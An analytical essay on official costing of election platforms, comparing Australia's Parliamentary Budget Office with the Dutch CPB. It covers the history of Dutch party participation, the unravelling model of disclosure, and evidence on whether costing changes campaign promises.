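The underlying cash balance is what Australians usually mean by the budget surplus or deficit. It leaves out most of the money that the government lends or invests, which the headline cash balance includes. For the Greens' plans, the two measures differ by A$184 billion over four years, mainly because the party wanted to set up a state-owned property developer and a public electricity company and to cancel student debt. On the underlying measure, their plans would look only slightly more expensive than Labor's or the Coalition's.

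The Coalition's plans would reduce the deficit over four years but increase it over eleven. It had promised to keep taxes at or below 23.9% of GDP. The PBO calculated that this would require A$141.3 billion in further tax cuts from 2030–31 onwards, because tax revenue tends to grow faster than the economy. The Coalition had not said which taxes it would cut. These cuts account for all of the deterioration, and a report that covered only four years, as the law allows, would not have included them.

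### Results that arrive after the vote

The Coalition published its own figures on 1 May, two days before polling day and after early voting had begun. They included A$118.2 billion of investment in nuclear power. Journalists and rival parties had hardly any time to examine that figure, which rested on the party's own modelling. The PBO's report came out on 20 June, nearly seven weeks after the Coalition had lost. It put the Coalition's overall budget effect close to what the party had announced, and it lists the plan for nuclear plants in seven locations among the party's ten largest commitments.

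Even an earlier report might not have settled the argument about nuclear power. The PBO says it can't cost complex infrastructure from its own resources, since even experts can take years to estimate the cost of a large project. If enough material is public, it may give a range of estimates based on other people's work. It doesn't judge whether builders could finish a project on time or whether it would achieve its purpose, and both questions are relevant to a plan for seven nuclear plants in a country that has never had one.

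Earlier publication would have helped more with the Coalition's public service cuts. The Coalition wanted to cut 41,000 jobs through what it called natural attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. After the election, the PBO revealed that the plan would have required A$1.56 billion in redundancy and incentive payments over six years, The Canberra Times reported. Voters who took "natural attrition" literally would not have expected these payments.

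The report gets little attention when it appears. In 2025 it ran to over 2,500 pages with all its costing documents, compared with 900 in 2022, and Parkinson found that it had very limited impact on public debate for the effort involved. He writes that people are likely to treat the report as "yesterday's news" when the government has won again. He still believes that the prospect of the report improves the debate before the vote. The Parliamentary Budget Office likewise argues that it encourages parties to announce fully costed promises and publish their platforms before polling day. This is plausible, since a party that expects an official figure later has good reason to get one privately first. But the evidence in Parkinson's review comes mostly from interviews with politicians and officials who already value the office.

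Parkinson proposed that the PBO explore publishing a list of potential promises every week during the campaign, without costings. He told The Canberra Times that it was "really hard for people to know what's a commitment and what's not", and that weekly costings would be "ridiculous" because there would be too little time to prepare them. This would require no change in the law, and the PBO already compiles the lists for the parties. Victoria's state budget office publishes such lists during state elections. The New South Wales office goes further and releases costings and statements of the parties' total budget impact before the vote.

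Parkinson also saw difficulties. Working out whether a candidate's remark is a party promise takes long discussions, and the party staff who could answer are busy campaigning. Promises change, and an incomplete or mistaken list could damage the PBO's credibility. Some of the resistance is political. One adviser told him it didn't make sense for a campaign to be "led by a PBO process" instead of political strategy. Parkinson therefore recommended only that the PBO explore the idea, and reached no firm conclusion about how it should work.

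The parliamentary committee that had commissioned the review published it on 12 March 2026. The head of the PBO, Sam Reinhardt (2026), welcomed it the same day in *Report release* and said her office would work through all 23 recommendations. The Canberra Times later reported that the PBO was considering them all. The outcome may depend on funding, since tracking promises takes staff. The committee's chair, Burns (2026), warned parliament in May that the PBO's funding shortfall would seriously erode the office's work if left unaddressed.

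Requiring costings before the vote would meet more resistance. In October 2026, the populist party One Nation objected to a push in one Australian state to force parties to have their campaign policies costed, calling the plan a "political stitch-up" (The Queenslander, *One Nation slams push to force campaign policy costing*, 2026). A party that campaigns against the political establishment can portray compulsory costing as an attack by its rivals, particularly if those rivals write the law.

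Belgian law requires parties with seats in the federal lower house to submit their priorities for costing before the vote to the Federal Planning Bureau, a state body similar to the CPB. The bureau first costed them for the 2019 election and did so again for 2024, publishing the results before polling day both times. However, the parties choose which priorities to submit, so a party can leave out an awkward promise, and the results can't show whether its whole programme adds up. The PBO examines far more of what a party has promised, but parties keep making promises until the last days of a campaign, and it can't cost them all before people vote. A country that wants a full costing in time has to make parties finish their plans early, as the CPB does with the ones that choose to take part.

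## Which Dutch parties have taken part since 1986

Three Dutch parties asked the CPB to cost their election plans in 1986. In 2002 all eight parties in parliament took part, and in 2012 the participants held 99% of the seats. In 2023 the parties that stayed out won a majority, and three of them went into government. In 2025 the participants held about two thirds of the seats.

### How the first costings came about

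In 1972, seven parties wrote essays for the economics journal ESB that contained hardly any figures. *The Quiet Revolution in Dutch Politics* (Birner, 2020) recounts how journalists went further before the 1977 election. Three reporters from the weekly Haagse Post interviewed the leaders of four parties and tested their plans with rough forecasts based on official data. They titled the interview with the VVD's leader "Wiegel's fairy tales" and interrupted politicians with remarks such as "this is nonsense".

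Two of the reporters did the same for a regional newspaper in 1981. Official statistics showed the Dutch economy shrinking by 2%, but each party had chosen its own growth figure for the next four years, from below 1% at the VVD to 2.25% at the Labour Party (PvdA). Labour's two representatives couldn't agree on how far real incomes would have to fall. The party's leader, Joop den Uyl, told his colleague to stop juggling with figures, saying they were "talking politics."

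By then the parties were looking for official backing. D66 asked the CPB to estimate the effects of its plans. The bureau was too busy with its forecasts and sent the party to the Finance Ministry, which produced some figures shortly before the vote. The Christian Democrats (CDA) also got an estimate from the ministry. The VVD told reporters that the ministry had approved its method, and admitted only when pressed that officials had doubts about the figures. The party could quote only the favourable part of the ministry's verdict because nobody had published it.

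Birner gives the journalists much of the credit for what followed. Albers is sceptical in *‘Je telt pas mee als je “meetelt”’* (2021), a history thesis at Leiden University. One of the reporters, Flip de Kam, told Albers he doubted that fear of critical journalists alone had sent the parties to the CPB. Albers puts more weight on mass unemployment, which had made it usual by the late 1970s for government and opposition alike to back up their economic plans with a CPB calculation. Coalition talks had also become more detailed, so a party with unrealistic plans risked having to drop them within weeks of the election. Labour also wanted to look like a sound partner again, because the other large parties blamed it for the state of public finances. Albers's explanation fits the evidence better, since parties had approached the CPB and the ministry before the 1981 interviews, though the 1977 interviews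 may still have played a part.

Labour, the CDA and the VVD sent their draft programmes to the CPB in 1985, but the forecast the bureau needed was not ready until April 1986. In January 1986 the VVD's leader, Ed Nijpels, called on his two rivals to publish their results, saying that a party that didn't was evidently hiding something. In May the three parties released their own costings, a week apart. These projected unemployment in 1990 at 470,000 under Labour's plans, 510,000 under the CDA's and about 520,000 under the VVD's. The CPB compared the three only after the election. Bos and Teulings, and also Birner, therefore date the first results to after the vote, but voters had been able to read about each costing in the newspapers before it.

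D66 and three small Christian parties had also asked for a costing. Because the forecast was late, the CPB could do only simple bookkeeping for them, and none of the four published the results. Albers thinks that D66 lacked the time to go further and that the Christian parties may have seen little point because they didn't expect to join a government.

In its joint report on the first round, the CPB wrote that competition for the lowest unemployment figure had apparently led parties to overestimate what was feasible. The three costings also rested on different information, because the CPB had made them at different times. In 1989 it published all the results together on 23 August, two weeks before the election, and it has published them before the vote ever since.

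### Twelve rounds

The table below gives the number of parties that took part in each round and their seat coverage, which is the share of seats they held in the outgoing parliament. The figures for the first ten rounds come from *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), the CPB's review of its 2021 round, with a correction to the 2006 figure. The figures for 2023 and 2025 are calculated from the official results of the preceding elections. The CPB held no round for the January 2003 election, which came too soon after the previous government fell.

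| Election | Parties taking part | Seat coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3 | 85% |
| 1989 | 4 | 95% |
| 1994 | 5 | 95% |
| 1998 | 5 | 87% |
| 2002 | 8 | 100% |
| 2006 | 8 | 95% (81% in the CPB's review) |
| 2010 | 9 | 99% |
| 2012 | 10 | 99% |
| 2017 | 11 | 89% |
| 2021 | 10 | 82% |
| 2023 | 8 | 69% |
| 2025 | 10 | 66% |

Bos and Teulings give quite different figures for two of these years: 123 of the 150 seats (82%) in 2002 and 139 seats (93%) in 2006. They label these as seats held before the election, but the numbers match the seats that the participating parties won in the election, apart from a one-seat error in 2002. The eight parties that took part in 2002 held every seat before the election and lost 28 of them to two newcomers, mainly the party of the populist Pim Fortuyn. Both sources are therefore roughly right about 2002, but Bos and Teulings count the newly elected parliament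 and the other source counts the outgoing one.

The CPB's review appears to contain a mistake for 2006. Its figure of 81% is the share of seats the eight parties won in May 2002, but the parliament leaving in 2006 had been elected in January 2003, when those parties won 142 seats, or 95%. With this correction, coverage stayed at 95% or more from 2002 to 2012 and then fell in every round.

This decline is not visible in the number of parties taking part, which was ten in 2012 and ten in 2025. The ten in 2025 together held a third fewer seats than the ten in 2012.

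### Why parties joined

GreenLeft (GroenLinks in Dutch), formed by several small left-wing parties, did not take part in 1989. Its leader, Ria Beckers, objected that the CPB's models left out the costs of pollution and unemployment, and said she could do the same sums on her own little computer. The party had costed its programme itself and dropped some proposals as too expensive. But without the CPB's figures, it had no good answer when Labour's leader, Wim Kok, called its plans castles in the air. D66's leader also called them unaffordable.

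GreenLeft won six seats, fewer than it had hoped, and its campaign review concluded that staying out of the costing had seriously harmed the party. Albers doubts that many voters cared, but the party believed they did, and the review advised it to take part next time.

Many members remained critical of the CPB. In 1993 the party's research bureau published a book of essays, several of which accused the CPB of narrowing political debate. Coen Teulings, then a GreenLeft member and later the CPB's director, blamed the politicians. He argued that they needed the CPB as a referee because they had protected so many expensive taboos, and that they could do without it if they made fewer unaffordable promises.

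According to Birner, GreenLeft took part in 1994 on condition that the round also covered the environment. The CPB brought in the national institute for public health and the environment to do this, which filled part of the gap in the test that GreenLeft had complained about. GreenLeft could probably set this condition because it was the first participant from outside the political centre.

Bos and Teulings describe the decisions by GreenLeft, and by the Socialist Party in 2002, to take part as part of an official change of strategy. Both wanted to look like serious opposition parties that might one day govern, so they needed an affordable alternative to the government's plans. The SGP, a small and strictly Protestant party, had no such ambition. It joined very reluctantly in 2002 because the ChristenUnie, its direct rival for Christian votes, had decided to do so.

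The PVV, the anti-Islam party of Geert Wilders, first took part in 2010. It did well at that year's election and agreed to support a minority government without joining it. Bos and Teulings claim that neither would have been likely without the costing. Their claim about the agreement is easier to believe, since the other parties had to write a budget that the PVV would vote for. Its electoral success may not have depended on the costing, because the PVV later stopped taking part and in 2023 won far more seats than it had in 2010.

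### Why parties stayed out

In 2021 the CPB invited thirteen parties, and three declined: the PVV, the Party for the Animals and the far-right Forum for Democracy (NL Times, *Political parties want higher burdens on companies in election plans*, 2021). However, Forum was one of seven parties that used a new option to have large reforms costed before the round began.

The CPB's review of that round found broad appreciation among the parties, but only seven of the thirteen it invited for an interview accepted: the VVD, the CDA, D66, GreenLeft, Labour, the ChristenUnie and the SGP. The three parties that had refused to take part in the round declined, as did the Socialist Party, Denk, which campaigns for the rights of minorities, and 50PLUS, a pensioners' party. The Socialist Party, Denk and 50PLUS had taken part in 2021 but did not in 2023, so the review included only the views of parties that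 would take part again.

Some of the satisfied parties still found the rules on what counted as a measure unclear or arbitrary. Several said that also taking part in PBL's separate analysis took a lot of time.

Participation fell from ten parties to eight in 2023. GreenLeft and Labour now stood as a single party, which reduced the count by one. Three other parties left, and two newcomers joined, Volt and the right-wing JA21.

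Those who refused gave several reasons, according to DutchNews.nl's *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* (2023). The Socialist Party's leader, Lilian Marijnissen, did not want an argument over a percentage point of economic growth. A spokesman for the Party for the Animals said that "not everything of value can be expressed in money" and that growth was behind many of the country's problems. Pieter Omtzigt, a popular independent member of parliament, had long argued that the CPB had too much influence over politics and policy. Several parties also complained that the CPB's models were "neo liberal", according to DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable*.

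BIJ1 (2022), a small party of the radical left, gave its reasons in a pamphlet. It argued that the CPB's calculations had very little predictive value and rested on ideological models. It also claimed to be the only party that really wanted to change the economic system, and said it had nothing to gain from a bureau that was not equipped to calculate such a change. The CPB's own warning about far-reaching reforms supports this second argument in BIJ1's case, whether or not the models are ideological. The argument is much weaker for a party that mainly wants to change tax rates and benefits.

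There are also practical reasons. Siegmann (2024), an economist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, explains in the ESB article *Doorrekening verkiezingsprogramma's moet worden herzien* that each party has to keep a team working on its costing. As the vote has split among more parties, the average party has become smaller and has fewer people to spare. Many would rather put their staff into marketing, especially as a costing almost never brings good news. The short notice in 2023 must have made the staffing problem worse.

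Siegmann suggests that the CPB should calculate the budget effects of a party's plans directly from its manifesto, without the party's help. Parties could then no longer cite a lack of time as a reason to stay out. Wim Suyker, a former CPB economist, had already done this on his own for some of the parties that stayed out in 2023. But manifestos are often vague (most had no financial section in 2023), so the CPB would have to guess what many promises meant, and the parties would dispute its guesses.

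It is hard to tell how much each of these reasons mattered, since a party that expected poor results would also prefer to give principled reasons for staying out. In Omtzigt's case, timing may have mattered as much as conviction. Five days after the deadline for signing up, he had still not said whether he would stand in the election. His new party, New Social Contract (NSC), then had to write its programme while the CPB was already costing other parties' programmes.

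### The 2023 election and its aftermath

Seven parties that had not taken part won 78 of the 150 seats in the November 2023 election. The PVV won 37 and became the largest party for the first time. NSC won 20 and BBB, a farmers' party, won seven. The Socialists won five, and Denk, the Party for the Animals and Forum for Democracy won three each. The eight parties whose manifestos were costed fell from 104 seats to 72. The participating parties had won 148 seats in 2010.

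The PVV, NSC and BBB then formed a government with the VVD, the only one of the four that the CPB had costed. Siegmann called this a low point. Three years before the election, Birner had written that no serious party dared to ignore the norm of being costed, and in 2021 Albers thought it unthinkable that a party that wanted to govern would do so. The PVV was already refusing or about to refuse when they wrote this, and it still entered government. Refusing together may have made this easier for the three parties, because a party with a costing can hardly insist on one from the others in coalition talks when most of them have none.

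The new cabinet took office in July 2024 and lost its majority in June 2025, when the PVV left the coalition over asylum policy, according to Wikipedia's *2025 Dutch general election*. For the election that October, NSC and BBB submitted their plans to the CPB for the first time. After a year in government, they were used to working with the bureau's figures, and unlike in 2023 they had an organisation in place when the round began. This probably made it easier to take part, though it doesn't explain why they wanted to.

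Seat coverage still fell, from 69% to 66%, because the PVV now held so many seats. The parties that stayed out in 2025 had 51 seats in the outgoing parliament, and 37 of these belonged to the PVV. If it had taken part, coverage would have been 91%. The columnist Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, says the Socialist Party and Forum for Democracy also refused. Denk and the Party for the Animals were absent too. Parties that had taken part in at least one earlier round (the PVV, the Socialists and Denk) held 45 of the 51 seats.

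Costed parties regained seats in the 2025 election, winning 106 of the 150, but the results don't show that voters rewarded parties for being costed. Among the costed parties, NSC lost all 20 of its seats just after taking part for the first time, and BBB lost three of its seven. Among those without a costing, the PVV fell to 26 seats, but Forum for Democracy more than doubled its total. The CDA gained 13 seats and JA21 gained eight, but both had also taken part in 2023, when they did badly.

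D66, the VVD and the CDA formed the next cabinet in early 2026, and the CPB had costed all three manifestos. Together they hold 66 seats, so they need support from other parties to pass a budget. They published their coalition agreement with a table of its yearly budget effects up to 2030. All three have submitted their plans to the CPB since the 1980s, so their return to power is little evidence of whether a party that refuses today would be kept out of government.

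## Why refusing to be costed can hurt a party, and when it does not

The CPB costs only the plans that parties submit, yet in 2010 the parties taking part held 99% of the seats. Bos and Teulings explained that the parties with the most solid and honest plans have a reason to volunteer, so voters infer that a party that refuses has unsound plans. Even a party with mediocre plans should then take part, because voters would assume something worse if it refused. In 2023, however, parties that had stayed out won a majority. The argument is valid, but it depends on conditions that Dutch elections only partly meet.

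### How silence becomes bad news

Bos and Teulings call their argument about silence the revelation principle, but its usual name is unravelling. Economists normally use "revelation principle" for a result in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who hold private information. According to this result, when bidders respond strategically to an auction's complicated rules, some simpler set of rules would produce the same outcome, with each bidder just reporting what the item is worth to them and having no reason to lie. This is useful for designing an auction, but it doesn't predict whether a party will volunteer for a costing.

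In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) both considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Such sellers can keep quiet but can't lie.

To apply this to manifestos, suppose the quality of parties' plans is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each party knows how good its own plans are, a costing reveals this exactly, and taking part is free. Every party wants voters to think as highly of its plans as possible.

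If no party has a costing, voters can only rate each one at the average, 50. A party at 80 would gain 30 points by submitting, and every other party above 50 would also gain. Once those parties have submitted, voters can infer that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, so they lower their estimate to 25. A party at 40 benefited from silence when voters rated it 50, but now it gains by submitting, as does every other silent party above 25. When those parties submit too, the average of the remaining silent parties drops to 12.5.

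In general, if voters rate silent parties at *x*, every party above *x* submits, and the remaining parties average *x*/2. The process stops only when *x* = *x*/2, which means *x* = 0. Only a party at the bottom has nothing to gain from a costing. A party that expects voters to reason this way will submit at once instead of waiting for each round.

Dutch participation grew over many years, but not in the order the model predicts. The first three parties to take part were the largest, and nobody has shown that they had the best plans.

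### When taking part has a price

Now suppose that a costing reduces a party's gain by *c* points, for example because its staff have less time to campaign. A party of quality *q* then gains *q* − *c* if it submits. Let *t* be the threshold below which parties stay silent. Voters who reason correctly judge the silent parties at *t*/2. A party at the threshold does equally well whether it submits or stays silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

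If *c* is 15, parties below 30 stay silent and voters judge them all at 15. A party at 25 would end up with 10 if it submitted, so it stays out. The threshold is twice *c* because somewhat better parties now stay silent too, and voters can't tell them from the weakest. If *c* reaches 50, no party submits.

Taking part in a costing uses staff time, and it also gives rivals figures to attack with. In October 2025, Jaspers described Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, using the CPB's figures to attack the VVD on television. The CPB had estimated that the VVD's plans would push more than 150,000 people into poverty, while his own party's would lift 170,000 out of it. Timmermans could quote that figure against the VVD because the VVD had taken part. Nobody could quote a CPB figure for the PVV, which had not. A costing with many indicators will make nearly every party look bad on at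 least one of them, and rivals will choose that one, so taking part can hurt even a party with sound plans.

### When voters don't notice

The model also assumes that voters notice when a party is missing from the results and think about why, which is a lot to expect. Suppose a share *s* of voters don't do this and rate every silent party at 50, but still believe the results of parties that have a costing. The other voters reason as before. A silent party's average rating is then 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2.

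If taking part is free again, the party at the threshold is indifferent when *t* = 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2, which simplifies to *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*). When half of the voters are naive, parties below 33 stay silent. Even if every voter is naive, the threshold is only 50, because a party with above-average plans still wants people to know it.

The two obstacles together keep more parties silent than either does alone. With both a cost and naive voters, the condition becomes *t* − *c* = 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2, and the threshold rises to (100*s* + 2*c*)/(1 + *s*). A cost of 15 would keep about a third of parties silent, as would an electorate that is half naive. The two combined would keep 53% silent.

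Some voters ignore costing and think the same of a party whether it submits or not. If taking part is free, these voters don't stop unravelling, because a party can still gain by impressing the voters who do pay attention. But they reduce how much a party can gain by submitting, which matters when taking part has a cost. If half of the electorate ignores costing and the other half reasons correctly, a cost of 15 keeps parties below 60 silent, instead of only those below 30, because submitting can improve the opinion of only half as many voters.

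This is probably the more realistic case. According to NL Times, the 2021 costing covered over two thousand measures, and Jaspers called the 2025 edition a maze that no normal person could get through.

### When voters want something else

The Grossman and Milgrom models assume that buyers agree on what makes a product good, but voters don't agree on what makes a policy good. If the evaluator measures something that a party's supporters don't value, the party neither gains from a good result nor loses from a bad one, so even a small disadvantage to taking part will keep it out. Its supporters may not mind its refusal, even if they correctly conclude that it would have done badly on economic growth.

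In its pamphlet against costing, the radical left-wing party BIJ1 objects that the CPB measured inequality by income and ignored wealth, where the biggest gaps are, and that the bureau doesn't count unpaid housework as labour. The party also rejects economic growth as a goal. A voter who agrees with this has little use for a CPB growth figure, however accurate it is.

A party faces a bigger problem if its supporters distrust the evaluator. They may see submitting as giving in to an institution they oppose, so the party loses votes by taking part, before anyone has seen a result. This loss can be added to *c*, but its size depends on who supports the party, not on the quality of its plans, so a party at 90 might refuse.

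Such refusals also make silence less informative about everybody else. Suppose that a fifth of parties never submit, whatever their quality, and that voters know this but can't tell which ones they are. Out of every 100 parties, 20 refuse on principle, with an average quality of 50. Another 0.8*t* stay silent because they are below the threshold, with an average of *t*/2. The threshold is where the average of this whole silent group equals *t*:

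(20 × 50 + 0.8*t* × *t*/2) / (20 + 0.8*t*) = *t*

The solution is about 31, so nearly a third of the parties with no objection to costing would also stay silent, even though taking part is free and every voter reasons perfectly. They can pass for parties that refuse on principle, which gives them a good reason to claim that they object on principle too.

Finally, refusing hurts a party only if voters know it could have had a costing. The CPB invites only parties that already have a seat, so when a party without one has no costing, voters can't infer anything about its plans.

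### What people make of silence in practice

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another player, the receiver, or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If both reason as the model assumes, senders show every number above 1, and receivers treat silence as a 1.

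In the experiment, senders showed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see, so withholding was a sensible response.

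That result came from players who did not get repeated feedback, and experience can change it. Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey, in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (1989), let sellers choose whether to reveal an item's value before buyers bid on it. Over repeated rounds, buyers learned to bid low for items they knew nothing about, and sellers revealed more. Voters get much less practice, because elections come every few years and, when a party refuses to be costed, voters usually never find out what a costing would have shown.

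Shoppers buy food far more often than they vote, but they too can fail to draw the right conclusion from missing information. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. While labels were voluntary, all the low-fat dressings had one and most of the fattier ones didn't. Unravelling had stopped partway, because the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content and the makers of the leaner ones had not added labels to distinguish them. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some of their buyers had evidently not inferred the high fat content from the missing label.

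Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics, usually because it is bad. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo looked at more than a thousand films and estimated that withholding a film from critics raised its American box office revenue by at least a tenth. Some of the audience apparently did not take the lack of reviews as a warning.

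Voluntary disclosure worked better for restaurants in Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C in 1998. Some cities required restaurants to display their grade cards, while others left it to the owner. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hygiene scores improved by similar amounts in both groups of cities. But the conditions were close to ideal. Inspectors graded every restaurant, so a missing card could only mean that the owner had chosen not to show it. Displaying the card was free, customers could compare it with those of neighbouring restaurants, and they all wanted good hygiene. A Dutch costing has none of these advantages. It takes months of work, runs to hundreds of pages, and measures things that voters disagree about.

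An article on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The CPB could do this for voters by printing an empty column for each party that declined to be costed, though this would be awkward for a bureau that is supposed to be neutral.

### The Dutch parties that refused

The work involved in taking part is a convincing reason for some of the refusals in 2023, when parties had little time to prepare. It is less convincing for the PVV in 2025, because the party had the largest group in parliament and the staff budget that comes with it, while JA21 took part with a single seat.

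NSC had the best excuse for not having its manifesto costed in 2023, because the party hardly existed when the CPB started work. A voter who knew this could reasonably conclude that NSC had too little time, and think no worse of its plans.

Vrij Nederland's *Onderhandelen kost geld (en dus ligt de formatie stil)* (2024) quotes Mona Keijzer of the farmers' party BBB, who called the costing a "ridiculous simplification of reality" and said that BBB wanted to invest and not be judged only on what things cost. She added that everyone in The Hague knew all the parties felt this way, but nobody had the balls to stop. If she was right, many parties had been taking part because they feared the consequences of refusing, as Bos and Teulings argued, and not because they believed in the figures. But BBB's objection was not absolute, since it submitted its plans two years later.

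The Party for the Animals is a clearer case of a party that wants different measures, since it objects to judging policy by money and growth. GreenLeft had a similar complaint in 1989 and joined once the costing covered the environment. The Party for the Animals did not join, even in 2025, when the costing also assessed every participant's plans on climate and nitrogen. Adding indicators can persuade a party to take part if it wants a broader assessment, but not if it rejects the existing measures.

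For the PVV and Forum for Democracy, voter distrust is probably the best explanation. Both campaign against the political establishment, and a state bureau's approval means little to voters who want that establishment defeated. But the PVV took part in 2010 and 2012, so distrust can't be the full explanation.

There is little sign that voters punished these parties for refusing. NL Times (2017) lists the PVV, 50PLUS and the Party for the Animals as the three parties that refused that year, and all three gained seats. In 2023 the PVV more than doubled its seats, while the Socialists and Forum, which had also refused, lost seats. These results don't prove that refusing is harmless, because the PVV might have done even better with a good costing, but other issues outweighed any penalty there was.

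Siegmann cites a poll by the television programme EenVandaag, published on the day of the 2023 costing, in which voters said they considered the costing important. This is consistent with the election result, since someone can disapprove of a refusal and still base their vote on immigration. The people who disapproved may also have supported other parties.

Refusing didn't protect BBB from a costing. *Waarom Eduard Bomhoff de voorkeur geeft aan een partij* (Bomhoff, 2023) reports that the former CPB economist Wim Suyker calculated a deficit of 4.5% of GDP under BBB's plans. Bomhoff, an economist and former health minister, called this fine ammunition for the party's opponents, but also a false picture. A party can dismiss an outsider's estimate more easily than the results of a process it has joined. Bos and Teulings had predicted that parties facing an analysis they hadn't asked for might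 eventually cooperate to avoid bad publicity. BBB's decision to take part in 2025 fits that prediction, though the party had other reasons too.

### Pressure from voters and pressure from insiders

Bos and Teulings point to voters, to the journalists and rivals who quote the results, and to coalition talks, where a party without a costing is a less attractive partner and starts at a disadvantage. Journalists, rivals and negotiators are much closer than ordinary voters to the people in Grossman and Milgrom's models. They notice every absence and have a professional interest in the reason for it. Many have also been through several rounds, which is the kind of practice that made buyers more sceptical in the laboratory.

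The record suggests that pressure came more from these insiders than from voters. In the 1980s, rival party leaders put pressure on parties without a published costing, and the SGP later joined because of its closest competitor. When BBB was late with its plans in August 2023, its opponents on Twitter used the delay against it (Jaspers, 2023, *Het doorrekenen van verkiezingsprogramma's komt voort uit een dwaas maakbaarheidsgeloof*). GreenLeft did blame its 1989 result on voters' reaction, but with little evidence.

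The PVV's decisions also make more sense as a response to potential coalition partners than to voters. In 2012 it brought down the minority government it had been supporting. It still had its plans costed that year, but the other large parties then refused to govern with it. By the next election, in 2017, it had stopped submitting its plans, since a costing could no longer help it into government. In 2025 it left another government, the VVD again ruled out governing with it, and it stayed out of that year's costing. If fear of voters had been the main reason to take part, the PVV would have had as much reason in 2017 as in 2010.

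Coalition partners can only insist on a costing if they have someone else to govern with. After the 2023 election, the costed parties were together four seats short of a majority, so any majority government had to include at least one party without a costing. Vrij Nederland reported in May 2024 that the VVD's talks with the PVV, NSC and BBB were going very badly on money, and called this unsurprising because none of those three had a costing. Refusing to be costed therefore did make the talks harder, but for the VVD as well as for the parties that had refused.

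This pressure can disappear suddenly. While costed parties hold most seats, a party that refuses risks exclusion from government. Once the refusers together hold a majority, the costed parties cannot form a majority government without at least one of them, and a party considering refusal has much less to fear. The 2025 election gave the costed parties a majority again, so they could form a government without the refusers.

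## What costing does to campaign promises

Costing made D66's 2025 tax promise precise, but the party did not keep it in the coalition talks. D66 submitted plans to the CPB that would lower taxes on income and work by almost €24 billion compared with the baseline. A few months later it signed a coalition agreement that raises them by €5.5 billion.

Costing might lead parties to make their promises more specific, drop the ones they can't fund, move closer to each other's plans, or keep more of their promises once in government. Supporters of costing tend to credit it with all four effects, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

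### Specific promises

The CPB can only cost a measure that a party has spelled out, so every participating party has to be specific, at least in its package. Bos and Teulings give the example of a party that wants to cut subsidies by €1 billion. It has to say which subsidies it would cut and by how much, because otherwise the bureau can't tell whether the law allows the cut or what the consequences would be.

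A promised saving often shrinks once the party fills in the details. Suppose a party promises to cut the civil service by 20%. The state employs tax inspectors, police officers and prison guards as well as the office workers in The Hague whom voters may picture. Cutting tax inspectors loses revenue, and few parties want to campaign on fewer police or closed prisons. If these groups make up half of the staff and the party spares them, a 20% cut to the rest reduces the total by only 10%. To reach 20%, the party would have to cut the other half by 40% and explain which work would stop.

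Luc van Liedekerke reported politicians' views of the process in a 2003 book on election costing. In the passages that Bos and Teulings quote, he says that costing confronts parties with hard choices they might otherwise have missed, and that discussion inside the party improves because people think twice before proposing something. "Wild politics is weeded out," he wrote. The politicians thought the parties benefited most and warned against exaggerating the direct benefit to the public.

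This is good evidence of how parties experience costing, but we can't tell from it how much their plans changed. The people who handle a costing for their party may also like it because it gives them a say over their colleagues' proposals. Bolhuis (2018) objects in *Van woord tot akkoord*, a Leiden University doctoral thesis, that the contributions to the 2003 book are reasoned opinions without empirical support.

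### Dropped promises

Before the 2006 election, sources at the CPB told the newspaper de Volkskrant that two large parties had overestimated how much they could save. According to DutchNews' *Manifesto finances under CPB fire* (2006), the CDA's manifesto counted on saving €4 billion through greater efficiency in health care, but the sources thought €2 billion was more realistic. Labour hoped to save €3.6 billion on the civil service, while the sources expected about €2.7 billion. If the sources were right, the CDA had to find another €2 billion, promise less or accept a larger deficit.

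Outsiders rarely see such a correction because the draft calculations stay secret. Nobody can therefore count the promises that parties have dropped, or tell whether a party dropped one because it was unaffordable or because it made an indicator look bad. Bos and Teulings describe parties starting with general targets, for example for the deficit or purchasing power, and then changing, deleting or adding measures until they fit the targets. This process probably removes some unfunded promises.

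A party can also leave its promises unfunded, as D66 did in 2025 with much of its extra spending. Costing discourages this only if a party expects voters, rivals or coalition partners to hold a deficit against it. And a party can find out without the CPB that a promise is too expensive, as GreenLeft did in 1989.

In Australia, one can at least compare a party's own total with the PBO's post-election figure, and in 2025 the two were close for the Coalition. However, the party may have got its figures from the PBO through private costings. If the PBO costs the same policy again using the same methods, the two figures will be close. The match then shows that the party reported the PBO's estimate honestly, but not that the estimate was right. The comparison also leaves out policies that the party abandoned after seeing a private costing, and close totals can hide surprises in the details, such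 as the redundancy payments behind the Coalition's public service cuts.

### Plans that moved further apart

The politicians in van Liedekerke's account also believed that costing brought the parties' programmes closer together and made it easier to form a government. Bolhuis tested both ideas and rejected them.

He took 31 indicators from the CPB's costings, such as defence spending and the purchasing power of pensioners. For each one, he measured the parties' average distance from the group mean and how that distance changed between 1986 and 2017. It shrank for seven indicators, stayed about the same for five and grew for nineteen.

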